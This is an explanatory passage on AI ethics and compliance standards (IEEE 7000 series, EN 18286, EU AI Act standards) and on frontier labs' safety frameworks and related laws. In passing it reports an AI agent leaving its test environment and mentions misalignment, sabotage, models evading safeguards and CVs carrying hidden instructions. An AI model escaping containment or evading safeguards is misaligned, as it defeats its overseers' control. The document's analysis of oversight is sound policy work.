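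Managers also settle conflicts between values. If engineers have time for either better privacy or faster service before release, patients get whichever one managers ranked higher, even though Spiekermann and Winkler say the method does not treat core values as trade-offs. The seven criteria narrow the choice, but in many cases they could support either order. A written ranking makes the choice easier to challenge. Some discretion is unavoidable, because the same order would not suit a telemedicine service and an ambulance dispatcher, but the standard could have given stakeholders a veto over rankings that put them at serious risk.

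### Other IEEE standards and CertifAIEd

A team that has ranked fairness first still has to work out how to build a fair system. IEEE 7000 "does not give specific guidance on the design of algorithms" for values such as fairness and privacy, according to the scope statement quoted in ISO/IEC/IEEE. The standard also applies mainly to design. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) rates the standard's coverage of deployment and monitoring as only partial, although a company can keep using the value register after release.

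Other standards in the IEEE 7000 series address particular values in more detail. IEEE 7001-2021 covers transparency in autonomous systems and defines levels from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, the general public and accident investigators. The groups are treated separately because a user may need a short explanation while an investigator needs a detailed log. Developers can state a level, and others can test whether the system reaches it.

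IEEE 7003-2024 covers bias in algorithms. Developers keep a "bias profile", a record of the people a system may affect, how well the data represents them and what the team did about unwanted bias. The screening software's profile would be a natural place to discuss career breaks. IEEE 7009-2024 covers fail-safe design, which means that a system that malfunctions should enter a state that limits harm. If the screening software detected a fault, it might send all applications to recruiters instead of rejecting people based on bad scores.

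IEEE also runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, with criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Trained assessors apply these criteria to an individual AI system, so a buyer can learn more about the product from this certificate than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The buyer should again ask how strict the criteria were. IEEE certifies individual professionals as well.

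### A standard for AI ethicists

European standards bodies have also set requirements for the people who give ethical advice. EN 18274:2026 came into force in Estonia on 17 August 2026, according to EVS's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026), an entry in the national standards catalogue. It covers the knowledge, skills and attitudes that AI ethicists need, including a strong understanding of European values and fundamental rights. The entry lists no EU law connected with the standard.

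CEN's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (draft, September 2025) describes 11 areas of competence, including impact assessment, auditing, ethical reasoning and mediation, though the final text may differ. Ethicists must demonstrate their knowledge through qualifications and experience, and their skills by being able to carry out the tasks. The draft is meant to serve as the basis for a certification scheme but sets no levels of proficiency, so whoever runs the scheme would have to decide how much philosophy or engineering is enough.

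Examiners can test much of this, for example by asking a candidate to explain duty ethics, identify who is missing from a stakeholder list or run a difficult meeting. They would find it harder to test whether she notices a moral problem that nobody has described to her, or will object when she could lose her job for it. The draft requires knowledge and skills but only recommends attitudes, so a certifier has the least power to enforce the part closest to moral character.

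Certified ethicists can also disagree. Two competent structural engineers should calculate roughly the same load for a bridge, but two competent ethicists might give the screening company opposite advice about releasing software that passes women at 84% of the rate for men. One might think any delay is worth the chance to help women, while the other might worry more that clients would return to recruiters who are more biased than the software. A certificate could show that both can explain their reasoning, but not which of them is right.

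The draft largely avoids this problem by treating ethicists as advisers "rather than judges of what is ethically correct". An internal committee must deliberate on the moral questions, and the organisation's leaders and relevant stakeholders make the final decision. This makes the role easier to standardise, since an adviser doesn't need the right answer to every moral question, but it also means management can reject good advice.

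Organisations are free to set the ethicist's responsibilities, but her contract must guarantee the independence she needs. At the screening company, that could mean the head of product can't dismiss her for opposing a release. The draft also requires ethicists to keep company information strictly confidential, but recommends that they set up safeguards for whistleblowers. If the company ignored her warning about career breaks, she could therefore help a colleague report the problem safely, but she might break her own professional rules by telling the applicants.

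## What do Europe's AI Act standards require?

JTC 21, the European committee behind the standard for AI ethicists, also writes the standards that support the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission has accepted one of these standards, a company that follows it can gain a legal advantage. By late October 2026, the Commission had accepted only EN 18286, on quality management. The two standards that deal most directly with fairness, one on bias and one on datasets, were still unfinished.

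### How the Act relies on standards

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 17 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to have a quality management system. The table applies each article to the screening company.

| Article | Subject | What the screening company might have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Discover that the software marks down career breaks, and fix it |
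| 10 | Data | Check whether its past applications resemble the ones it will score |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Describe how it built and tested the software |
| 12 | Logging | Make the software record its activity automatically |
| 13 | Information for clients | Explain for which applicants the scores are less accurate |
| 14 | Human oversight | Let a recruiter understand, question and override a score |
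| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | State how accurate the scores are, and resist CVs with hidden instructions |
| 17 | Quality management | Write down who does all this, how, and with what records |

The Act sets out what providers must achieve and mostly leaves the methods open. For example, Article 10 requires "sufficiently representative" data but doesn't specify how many past applications from women over 50 would be sufficient. Lawmakers expected standards to fill in such details.

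In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the AI Act standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects in the request, including risk management, datasets, human oversight and cybersecurity. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but do not help draft the standards. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the Act and, if so, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which creates the presumption of conformity.

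Suppose the screening company follows a dataset standard that the Commission has cited, but an inspector suspects that the company's data contains too few women returning from career breaks. The inspector would have to prove that the data breaks the law. If the company had used its own method instead, it would have to show that the method was good enough.

The presumption applies only to the requirements that a standard covers, as the European Commission notes in its request, and an annex to each cited standard matches the standard's clauses to articles of the Act. The presumption ends if the Commission withdraws the citation. It also concerns only the AI Act, so a rejected applicant could still sue for discrimination.

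Providers of hiring software check their own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the product before sale. For some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, Article 43 lets a provider do the same only if it has applied harmonised standards covering the relevant requirements. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a government. Finishing the standards could therefore reduce outside scrutiny of biometric systems, although many people would want more of it.

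### A fallback for fundamental rights

Article 41 lets the Commission write its own rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, depart from what it asked for, or produce standards that "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". In each case, the Commission must also find that no suitable standard has been cited or is likely to be cited within a reasonable period. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, and a provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

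The clause on fundamental rights gives JTC 21 a reason to take rights seriously, since the Commission could otherwise replace its work. But the Act doesn't define "insufficiently". If a standard on bias required companies to measure the gap between women and men but set no limit on it, some people would call that insufficient and others sensible flexibility. The Commission would have to decide, and it would need the technical expertise it had hoped to get from the committee.

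According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025.

### Quality without the customer

The most detailed public text of the quality standard is CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went out for comment that October. Some details may have changed before publication.

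The draft defines quality as having the characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements, chiefly those of the AI Act. ISO's general vocabulary defines it as the degree to which an object's inherent characteristics fulfil requirements, but the European drafters removed "degree" and "inherent" and inserted "regulatory". A note adds that the draft's definition differs from ISO 9001, where quality includes what customers expect.

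This helps job applicants in some ways. The screening company's customers are employers, who might like software that quickly rejects people with career breaks. The company could count their satisfaction as evidence of quality under ISO 9001, but not under the European definition, because the Act protects applicants whether or not employers care about them. The company also can't drop fairness from its objectives when business is poor, as it could under ISO 31000.

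A drawback of the definition is that it omits the word "degree". A product therefore either has quality or lacks it, and a company gains nothing under the definition by treating applicants better than the law requires. The European draft also narrows "requirement" by leaving out needs that are "generally implied", which ISO's usual definition includes. Most applicants would expect a person to look at their application if the software found it unusual, but under the draft that expectation doesn't count unless a law requires such a review.

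The definition also doesn't settle what the Act's open terms mean. A company's data must be "sufficiently representative" to have quality, and EN 18286 requires the company to assign someone to ensure this and to keep records. The dataset standard should give more detail on how to do this, but JTC 21 hasn't finished writing it.

### What a provider has to do

The provider first identifies the legal requirements for each of its systems and writes a compliance strategy. For each requirement in Articles 9 to 15, it chooses a cited standard, a common specification, another standard or its own solution. If it uses either of the last two, it must justify its measures and give objective evidence that they meet the requirement. The draft gives the example of a fall detector manufacturer that develops its own method after an in-depth risk assessment.

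The screening company would be in a similar position in 2026, because the only cited standard, EN 18286, covers none of these articles' requirements except the basic duty to write technical documentation. The company would have to explain in writing why a gap of one percentage point in wrongful rejections is good enough. This is more than ISO/IEC 42001 requires, because the explanation has to refer to the law as well as the company's own policy.

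Top management must make someone responsible for ensuring that risk management covers fundamental rights, health and safety. A specific role must also be accountable for approving risk controls. The company can hire a consultancy to do the work but remains responsible for it.

The draft distinguishes between two kinds of risk, and a note warns providers not to confuse them. The first is risk to the quality system itself, for example if the only engineer who understands the fairness test resigns, and the second is risk to people, such as applicants the software wrongly rejects. A company that managed only the first kind could still have a discriminatory product, even if its quality system ran well.

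After release, the provider monitors the system, corrects failures and reports serious incidents to the authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, so the screening company might have to report unlawful discrimination even if its software has injured nobody. This reporting duty is familiar from product safety, but it will be harder to apply to fairness because a pattern of unfair rejections is less obvious than a fire and may take months of statistics to find.

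The draft is weaker than ISO/IEC 42001 on internal reporting. The international standard has a control that requires a process for reporting concerns, whereas the European draft says only that the provider "can" set one up, and recommends features such as anonymity and protection from reprisals. A tester at the screening company would still have some legal protection, because the Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of it.

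### Consulting the people affected

An annex to the draft describes how to consult people about fundamental rights. The provider should begin before it designs the system, identify who the system could harm, and focus on people who are disadvantaged or under-represented. It should give them enough information to understand how the system might affect them, and tell them the outcome of the consultation. If it can't reach them, it should consult credible independent sources, such as human rights organisations.

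The consultation can cover the rules for deciding which risks are acceptable. A charity for carers could tell the screening company that a gap of one percentage point is too large, or that the total number of wrongful rejections matters more than the gap. The consultation can also lead a provider to change the system's purpose. In this respect, the annex resembles IEEE 7000, in which a company discusses what people value before it decides whether to build.

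It is also stricter about research on people than many companies would expect. A provider must tell people about any material risks and get their express consent before observing how strongly a system affects them. For the screening company, that could rule out testing a new version on real applicants without telling them.

However, the annex is informative, not binding, and the presumption of conformity depends only on the standard's binding clauses. Consultation is the part of the standard most likely to reveal an ethical problem, but a company could skip it, follow everything else and have the same legal position as a company that spent three months talking to carers. The drafters could have made some form of consultation compulsory and left the method open.

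### The parts of Article 17 it covers

Article 17 lists 13 things that a quality management system must include, such as a compliance strategy, test procedures, data management and clear responsibilities. The draft's table of correspondence covers all 13, as well as the duty in Article 72 to monitor systems after release and the basic duty in the first sentence of Article 11 to write technical documentation.

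One of the 13 is the risk management system that Article 9 requires. The draft covers it only if the provider's risk management complies with Article 9, and EN 18286 doesn't set out how to achieve that. In 2028, an authority might ask the screening company about career breaks. The company's EN 18286 records would support a presumption that it has the right procedures and responsibilities, but not that it had properly managed the risk to women with career breaks. To show that, the company would need a cited standard on risk management, or its own evidence.

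The draft doesn't cover Article 17(2), under which a provider's effort should be proportionate to its size, as long as protection doesn't suffer. A start-up with eight employees therefore has to work out for itself how much paperwork is enough. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, has since extended a simplified form of quality management from the smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones, according to its recitals.

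Companies can now use EN 18286 to prepare for Article 17 of the AI Act with some confidence, but a provider that follows the standard fully must still prove on its own that its data, human oversight and treatment of risk are lawful. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* therefore overstates the standard's effect when it says that it "changes everything".

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

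The European Commission decided that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which many companies already had, would not satisfy Article 17, because the international standard's goals and definitions don't match those of the Act's quality system. The Commission asked for a new standard that focuses on compliance.

The mismatch arises mostly because ISO/IEC 42001 leaves so many decisions to the company, including which products its management system covers. The screening company could leave out its newest product and keep its certificate, but Article 17 would still apply to that product if it were high-risk.

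A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could keep its internal reviews and much of its record-keeping. The European drafters adapted several clauses from that standard, including those on management's duties, the quality policy and the correction of failures, and an annex matches the two standards clause by clause. The company would mainly have to replace its own objectives with legal ones and add what the Act specifically requires, such as reporting serious incidents.

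A certificate can also serve as evidence. An authority may well be impressed by a company's five years of audited records, but it doesn't have to presume from them that the company complies.

### From request to citation

The Official Journal cited EN 18286 almost three and a half years after the Commission's request. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, countries could comment on the draft from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. They also voted on it, and 17 partner and liaison organisations could comment. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, lists 12 July 2026 as the date the standard was adopted. The citation took effect on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

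By the time the draft went out for comment, CEN and CENELEC had decided to speed up work on the standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional package of measures from October 2025, intended to make the main standards available by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. If countries supported a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a final vote.

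Skipping the vote means the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, after publishing the current one. A disability organisation might point out that a draft overlooks blind applicants, but most countries could approve the text anyway. Companies could then follow the standard for years before the committee fixes the problem, and they would have a presumption of conformity if the Commission cites it. CEN and CENELEC argue that the process remains open, since working groups see each draft and anyone can comment through a national body. But people have less reason to comment if their comments can't affect the current version. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) addresses separate criticism of the secrecy of the drafting.

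### The unfinished standards

According to the European Parliament's briefing, every other standard in the Commission's request was still under development on 21 October 2026. The table lists the main ones.

| Standard | Subject | Articles it supports | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17, 72 and part of 11 | Published and cited |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft, out for comment during 2026 |
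| prEN 18284 | Datasets | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10, through the dataset standard | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft, submitted for comment in 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |

The risk standard is among the furthest advanced. JTC 21 finished a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Finland took comments from 10 May to 9 July 2026, as SFS's *Ehdotuksen tiedot* (2026) records, while readers in Germany could comment on CEN-CENELEC's text until 11 November. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18228* (2026) warns readers not to refer to the draft as a European Standard until the committee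 finishes its work. EN 18228 doesn't exist yet, so a vendor can't truthfully advertise compliance with it.

Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for bias and take measures against it. The dataset standard covers these duties partly by referring to requirements in the bias standard, so a provider will need both. If the bias standard were delayed, the screening company would lack a complete method for dealing with bias, the problem that worries its applicants most.

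JTC 21 has also reorganised its work on trustworthiness. In October 2025 it planned one standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, and another on accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, according to Portail Qualité, logging, transparency and human oversight each had a separate part. Portail Qualité's list of the committee's main drafts no longer included a general standard on accuracy and robustness, but it included one on evaluating computer vision. An international draft covers systems that process language and could help a company whose software reads CVs.

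The part on logging is the most concrete. The table of contents of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) lists sections on the events a system should record so that its provider and users can monitor it. Extra rules apply to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features. Their logs cover when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input it tried to match and who reviewed the result. Such a log could greatly help a person whom the police wrongly stopped, if she or her lawyer can see it.

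### How the risk draft treats fundamental rights

The quality draft quotes several definitions from the risk draft, and these are the clearest public evidence of how the committee wants companies to assess harm to rights. Harm can be psychological, social or economic as well as physical. For a fundamental right, a provider judging severity has to consider:

- the nature and strength of the harm
- how many people it affects
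- whether anyone can undo it
- whether it falls on children or on others who are disproportionately at risk

These factors improve on a plain 1-to-5 scale because a team has to explain why it chose a number, but they don't tell the team how to weigh one factor against another. Suppose the screening software collects the home addresses of 5,000 applicants without needing them, and also causes 20 carers to miss out on an interview. The data collection affects far more people, but the company can delete the addresses, whereas somebody else will have the job by the time anyone notices the missed interviews. Two careful teams could follow the definition and rank these problems in opposite orders.

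The committee also lists four optional ways to check whether controls on such risks work. A provider can consult affected people or organisations that represent them, test the system in real conditions, ask a group of independent experts to review it, or consult the public bodies that enforce fundamental rights. Consulting a public body would suit the screening company well, since a national equality body knows far more about discrimination in hiring than a software team does. However, such bodies may not have the staff to answer every company that asks.

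Annexes to the risk draft explain the sources of fundamental rights law and the scope and strength of particular rights. JTC 21 is also preparing a technical report on assessing impacts on fundamental rights, which companies will not have to follow. Some critics doubt that rights should be treated as risks at all, a question more about acceptable risk than about drafting.

### The postponement

The requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the requirements for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original August 2026 date.

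In the recitals, the European Union cites the late standards as one reason for the delay. Together with the slow creation of national authorities and assessment systems, they had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Companies had a fair complaint, because without a standard they must interpret terms like "sufficiently representative" themselves. A large firm can pay lawyers and engineers to do this, but a small one may guess wrongly, or buy an expensive system and find a year later that the standard recommends something else.

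Still, the standards are voluntary, and the quality draft points out that lawmakers write essential requirements so that companies can show compliance without using standards. By postponing the Act, lawmakers let a technical committee's progress affect when people receive legal protection. Job applicants whom hiring software treats unfairly have to wait 16 months longer for the protection of Articles 9 to 15, although discrimination and data protection law already apply to them. Lawmakers could instead have kept the old date and told authorities not to fine companies that had made a documented effort in good faith. Companies would have had less certainty, but the best prepared would have started protecting applicants sooner.

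The same Regulation made some fairness testing easier. To check whether software disadvantages an ethnic group, a company needs to know the ethnicity of the people in its data, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The Regulation extends this permission to organisations that use these systems, and to providers and users of other AI. An employer could therefore test the screening software itself rather than rely on the seller's results.

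It also provides for more standards. Some companies must comply with both the AI Act and another product law, such as the one on medical devices. The Commission is to request standards that help them meet both sets of rules without repeating tests and paperwork. JTC 21 would first have to finish the standards that these will build on.

The new dates don't depend on the committee's progress. If the standard on bias is late again, the screening company will still have to meet Article 10 from 2 December 2027, unless lawmakers postpone the rules a second time. Waiting for the standard puts both the company's business and its applicants at risk. Meanwhile, the company could test for bias with the methods in existing ISO/IEC documents and record why it chose them, since it will need that justification if no cited standard is ready.

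### No standards for general-purpose models

The Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models, according to the European Parliament. The Commission refers developers to a voluntary code of practice, which it presents as a comparable tool. However, the code gives no presumption of conformity, because only harmonised standards can do that. The detailed safety commitments for the most capable models are therefore mostly in the code and in documents that the developers write themselves.

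## What do AI companies' own safety protocols commit them to?

Developers began writing frontier safety frameworks before any law required them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve such frameworks.

In a typical framework, a company sets a threshold for each dangerous capability it tests for, specifies safeguards for models that reach it, and states who may approve a release. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could "significantly help" people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic plans to keep using filters to block dangerous answers, rewarding outsiders who find ways around the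 filters, and protecting the models from theft. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether a release can go ahead.

This resembles the screening company's fairness protocol, but Anthropic's threshold is much harder to apply. A tester can calculate whether the women's pass rate is below 90% of the men's. Anthropic has to infer the danger from indirect tests, because letting untrained people try to build a weapon would be unsafe, and then judge what counts as "significantly".

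Anthropic at first relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 it switched to arguing that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out numbered claims, such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", where misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Readers can dispute each claim, which they can't do with a bare score. But competent people may disagree about whether an argument is strong enough, and Anthropic's executives make the final decision.

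### Three frameworks in December 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have similar documents: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

OpenAI classifies a model as "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and as "Critical" if it could open new routes. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

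At Google DeepMind, a designated internal body must approve a safety case before any broad release, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms and policies. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
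| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; misalignment and automated AI research |
| Who approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and a trust | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | A designated internal body |
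| Role of competitors | Some commitments to delay apply only if rivals are behind or are equally careful | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar ones | Security measures work fully only if the industry adopts them |

Crossing a threshold does not usually prevent a release. In September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The designation required OpenAI to have stronger safeguards but did not bar it from releasing the model.

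All three companies leave the decision to their own people. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version, welcomes its higher security standard but calls the new governance section thin and notes the limited accountability to outsiders. Anthropic goes somewhat further by requiring that its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust also approve any release it justifies largely by arguing that rivals' models pose similar risks. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

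### Commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first policy contained a much firmer promise. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The two screening companies faced the same prisoner's dilemma.

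The argument is reasonable for one company but worrying if every company accepts it, since each could continue because the others do. Anthropic partly addresses this by making some promises conditional. If it has or is about to have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match those measures or delay. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. Companies keep much of the relevant evidence secret, so these promises may rarely take effect, even when competitors are in fact behind or have strong safety measures.

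OpenAI made a similar change earlier, in April 2025, when it dropped its commitment not to release any model presenting more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). It also gave itself permission to "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly.

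Experts disagreed about the new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Some praised its clearer risk categories and its attention to models that evade safeguards. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also called the structure more sensible, but objected that OpenAI generally didn't specify how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

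Other changes made the frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers in September 2025 and raised its security standard for misuse risks in April 2026. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and must sometimes obtain an outside review. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, after an AI agent left its test environment and Astra appeared to be nearing the Critical threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also paused some training and made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, and that this monitoring requires about 20% extra computing.

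Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that leading companies "quietly backed away" from some protocols. "Quietly" is unfair to Anthropic, which publishes old versions of its protocol and a list of changes, although changes a company discloses can still weaken its commitments.

### How Anthropic met a threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much judgement these rules require. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one, so if better chips and methods normally multiply the effective computing power behind AI by 9 each year, they would instead multiply it by 81 (9 × 9),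 not 18.

In July 2026 Anthropic revised this threshold to clarify that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. Anthropic reasoned that a steady trend may simply continue, while the threshold is meant to detect the start of a dramatic acceleration. The distinction is sensible, but it is uncomfortable for a company to refine a threshold as its own models approach it.

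In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR disclosed in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate safety concern, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell which reason mattered more.

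*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. Under the policy, it must now obtain an outside review whenever it publishes a risk report that covers a model past the threshold and omits important information. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop unless one of the conditions about competitors applies.

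Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes the company's recent actions as voluntary and unilateral in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the pause. The strongest restriction therefore seems to have come from executives' judgement rather than a rule, and they could presumably lift it the same way.

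### The principles these frameworks serve

The three frameworks mainly serve the principle of avoiding harm, and only where the harm would be extreme, but they also protect a few other principles. Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours", as quoted in iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Such a model would threaten people's autonomy and could damage democratic debate. Internal reporting and outside reviews also support accountability.

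None of the frameworks sets a threshold for discrimination, everyday breaches of privacy or job losses. If the screening company built its application summaries on one of these models, the framework would have led the developer to test whether the model helps people make weapons, but not whether it describes a woman's career break less favourably than a man's, so the screening company would have to check that itself.

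Anthropic says it wants to keep its safety policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and that its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society address other concerns. Google likewise presents its framework as a complement to its other practices and a way to develop AI consistent with its AI Principles. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Wrongly rejecting qualified women for jobs is plausible and measurable, but it isn't severe in the sense of killing thousands of people, and it isn't new because recruiters did it long before AI.

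Good arguments support this focus. A team with a short list of risks is less likely to neglect the worst ones, and laws already cover discrimination and privacy. A pandemic is also irreversible, while companies can correct many unfair outputs after release.

Critics reply that the definition of severe harm leaves out important risks. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025, saying it did "not fit the criteria for inclusion". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that persuasive AI partly requires a society-wide response, but argued that this didn't excuse OpenAI from addressing it.

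The companies' other policies also lack the features that make a frontier framework constrain the developer. A usage policy mostly restricts what customers may do. It doesn't usually set a level of bias at which the developer must hold back its own model, or name an executive who must approve an exception. A fairness policy could also include a threshold, a test and a named decision-maker, as the screening company's protocol does, although a general-purpose model would need many tests to cover its different uses.

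Military use raises a similar problem. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, writes that experts who ranked Anthropic first for safety also criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Iran that killed around 120 girls. Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know how the military had used the system, and that even such a use would not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. A framework about catastrophic capabilities does little to settle whether a human making the final decision is enough to make such a use acceptable.

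### How the law uses company frameworks

Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have built on these voluntary documents. In each case, the developer still writes the framework but also has duties to a public authority.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Published July 2025; voluntary | Write a framework, assess systemic risks, report serious incidents | None under the code; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
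| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a framework and comply with it, report critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; due to take effect 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, while Meta declined. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. In Europe, OpenAI must therefore consider manipulation even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights, which at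 least brings fairness and privacy into the process. Signing is voluntary, but all developers of these models must comply with the Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce against them since August 2026.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking a commitment in the framework can violate the law. But each developer sets its own risk thresholds, and one that promises little has less to comply with. The same problem arises under ISO/IEC 42001 when an auditor checks a company against its own policy.

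SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. Anthropic could cite its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and any developer could map its framework to NIST's. This requirement gives voluntary standards some legal relevance, but developers could probably satisfy it by explaining how they use a standard for their records and meetings, without adopting any particular limit on risk.

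New York lawmakers amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, though its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter. The state is also creating an office to oversee developers.

Companies have responded to legal requirements by writing additional documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with California's law and the EU code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic also has separate compliance documents. Separate documents can make legal duties clearer, but readers may assume that a regulator can enforce every promise in the better-known document, when some may be voluntary.

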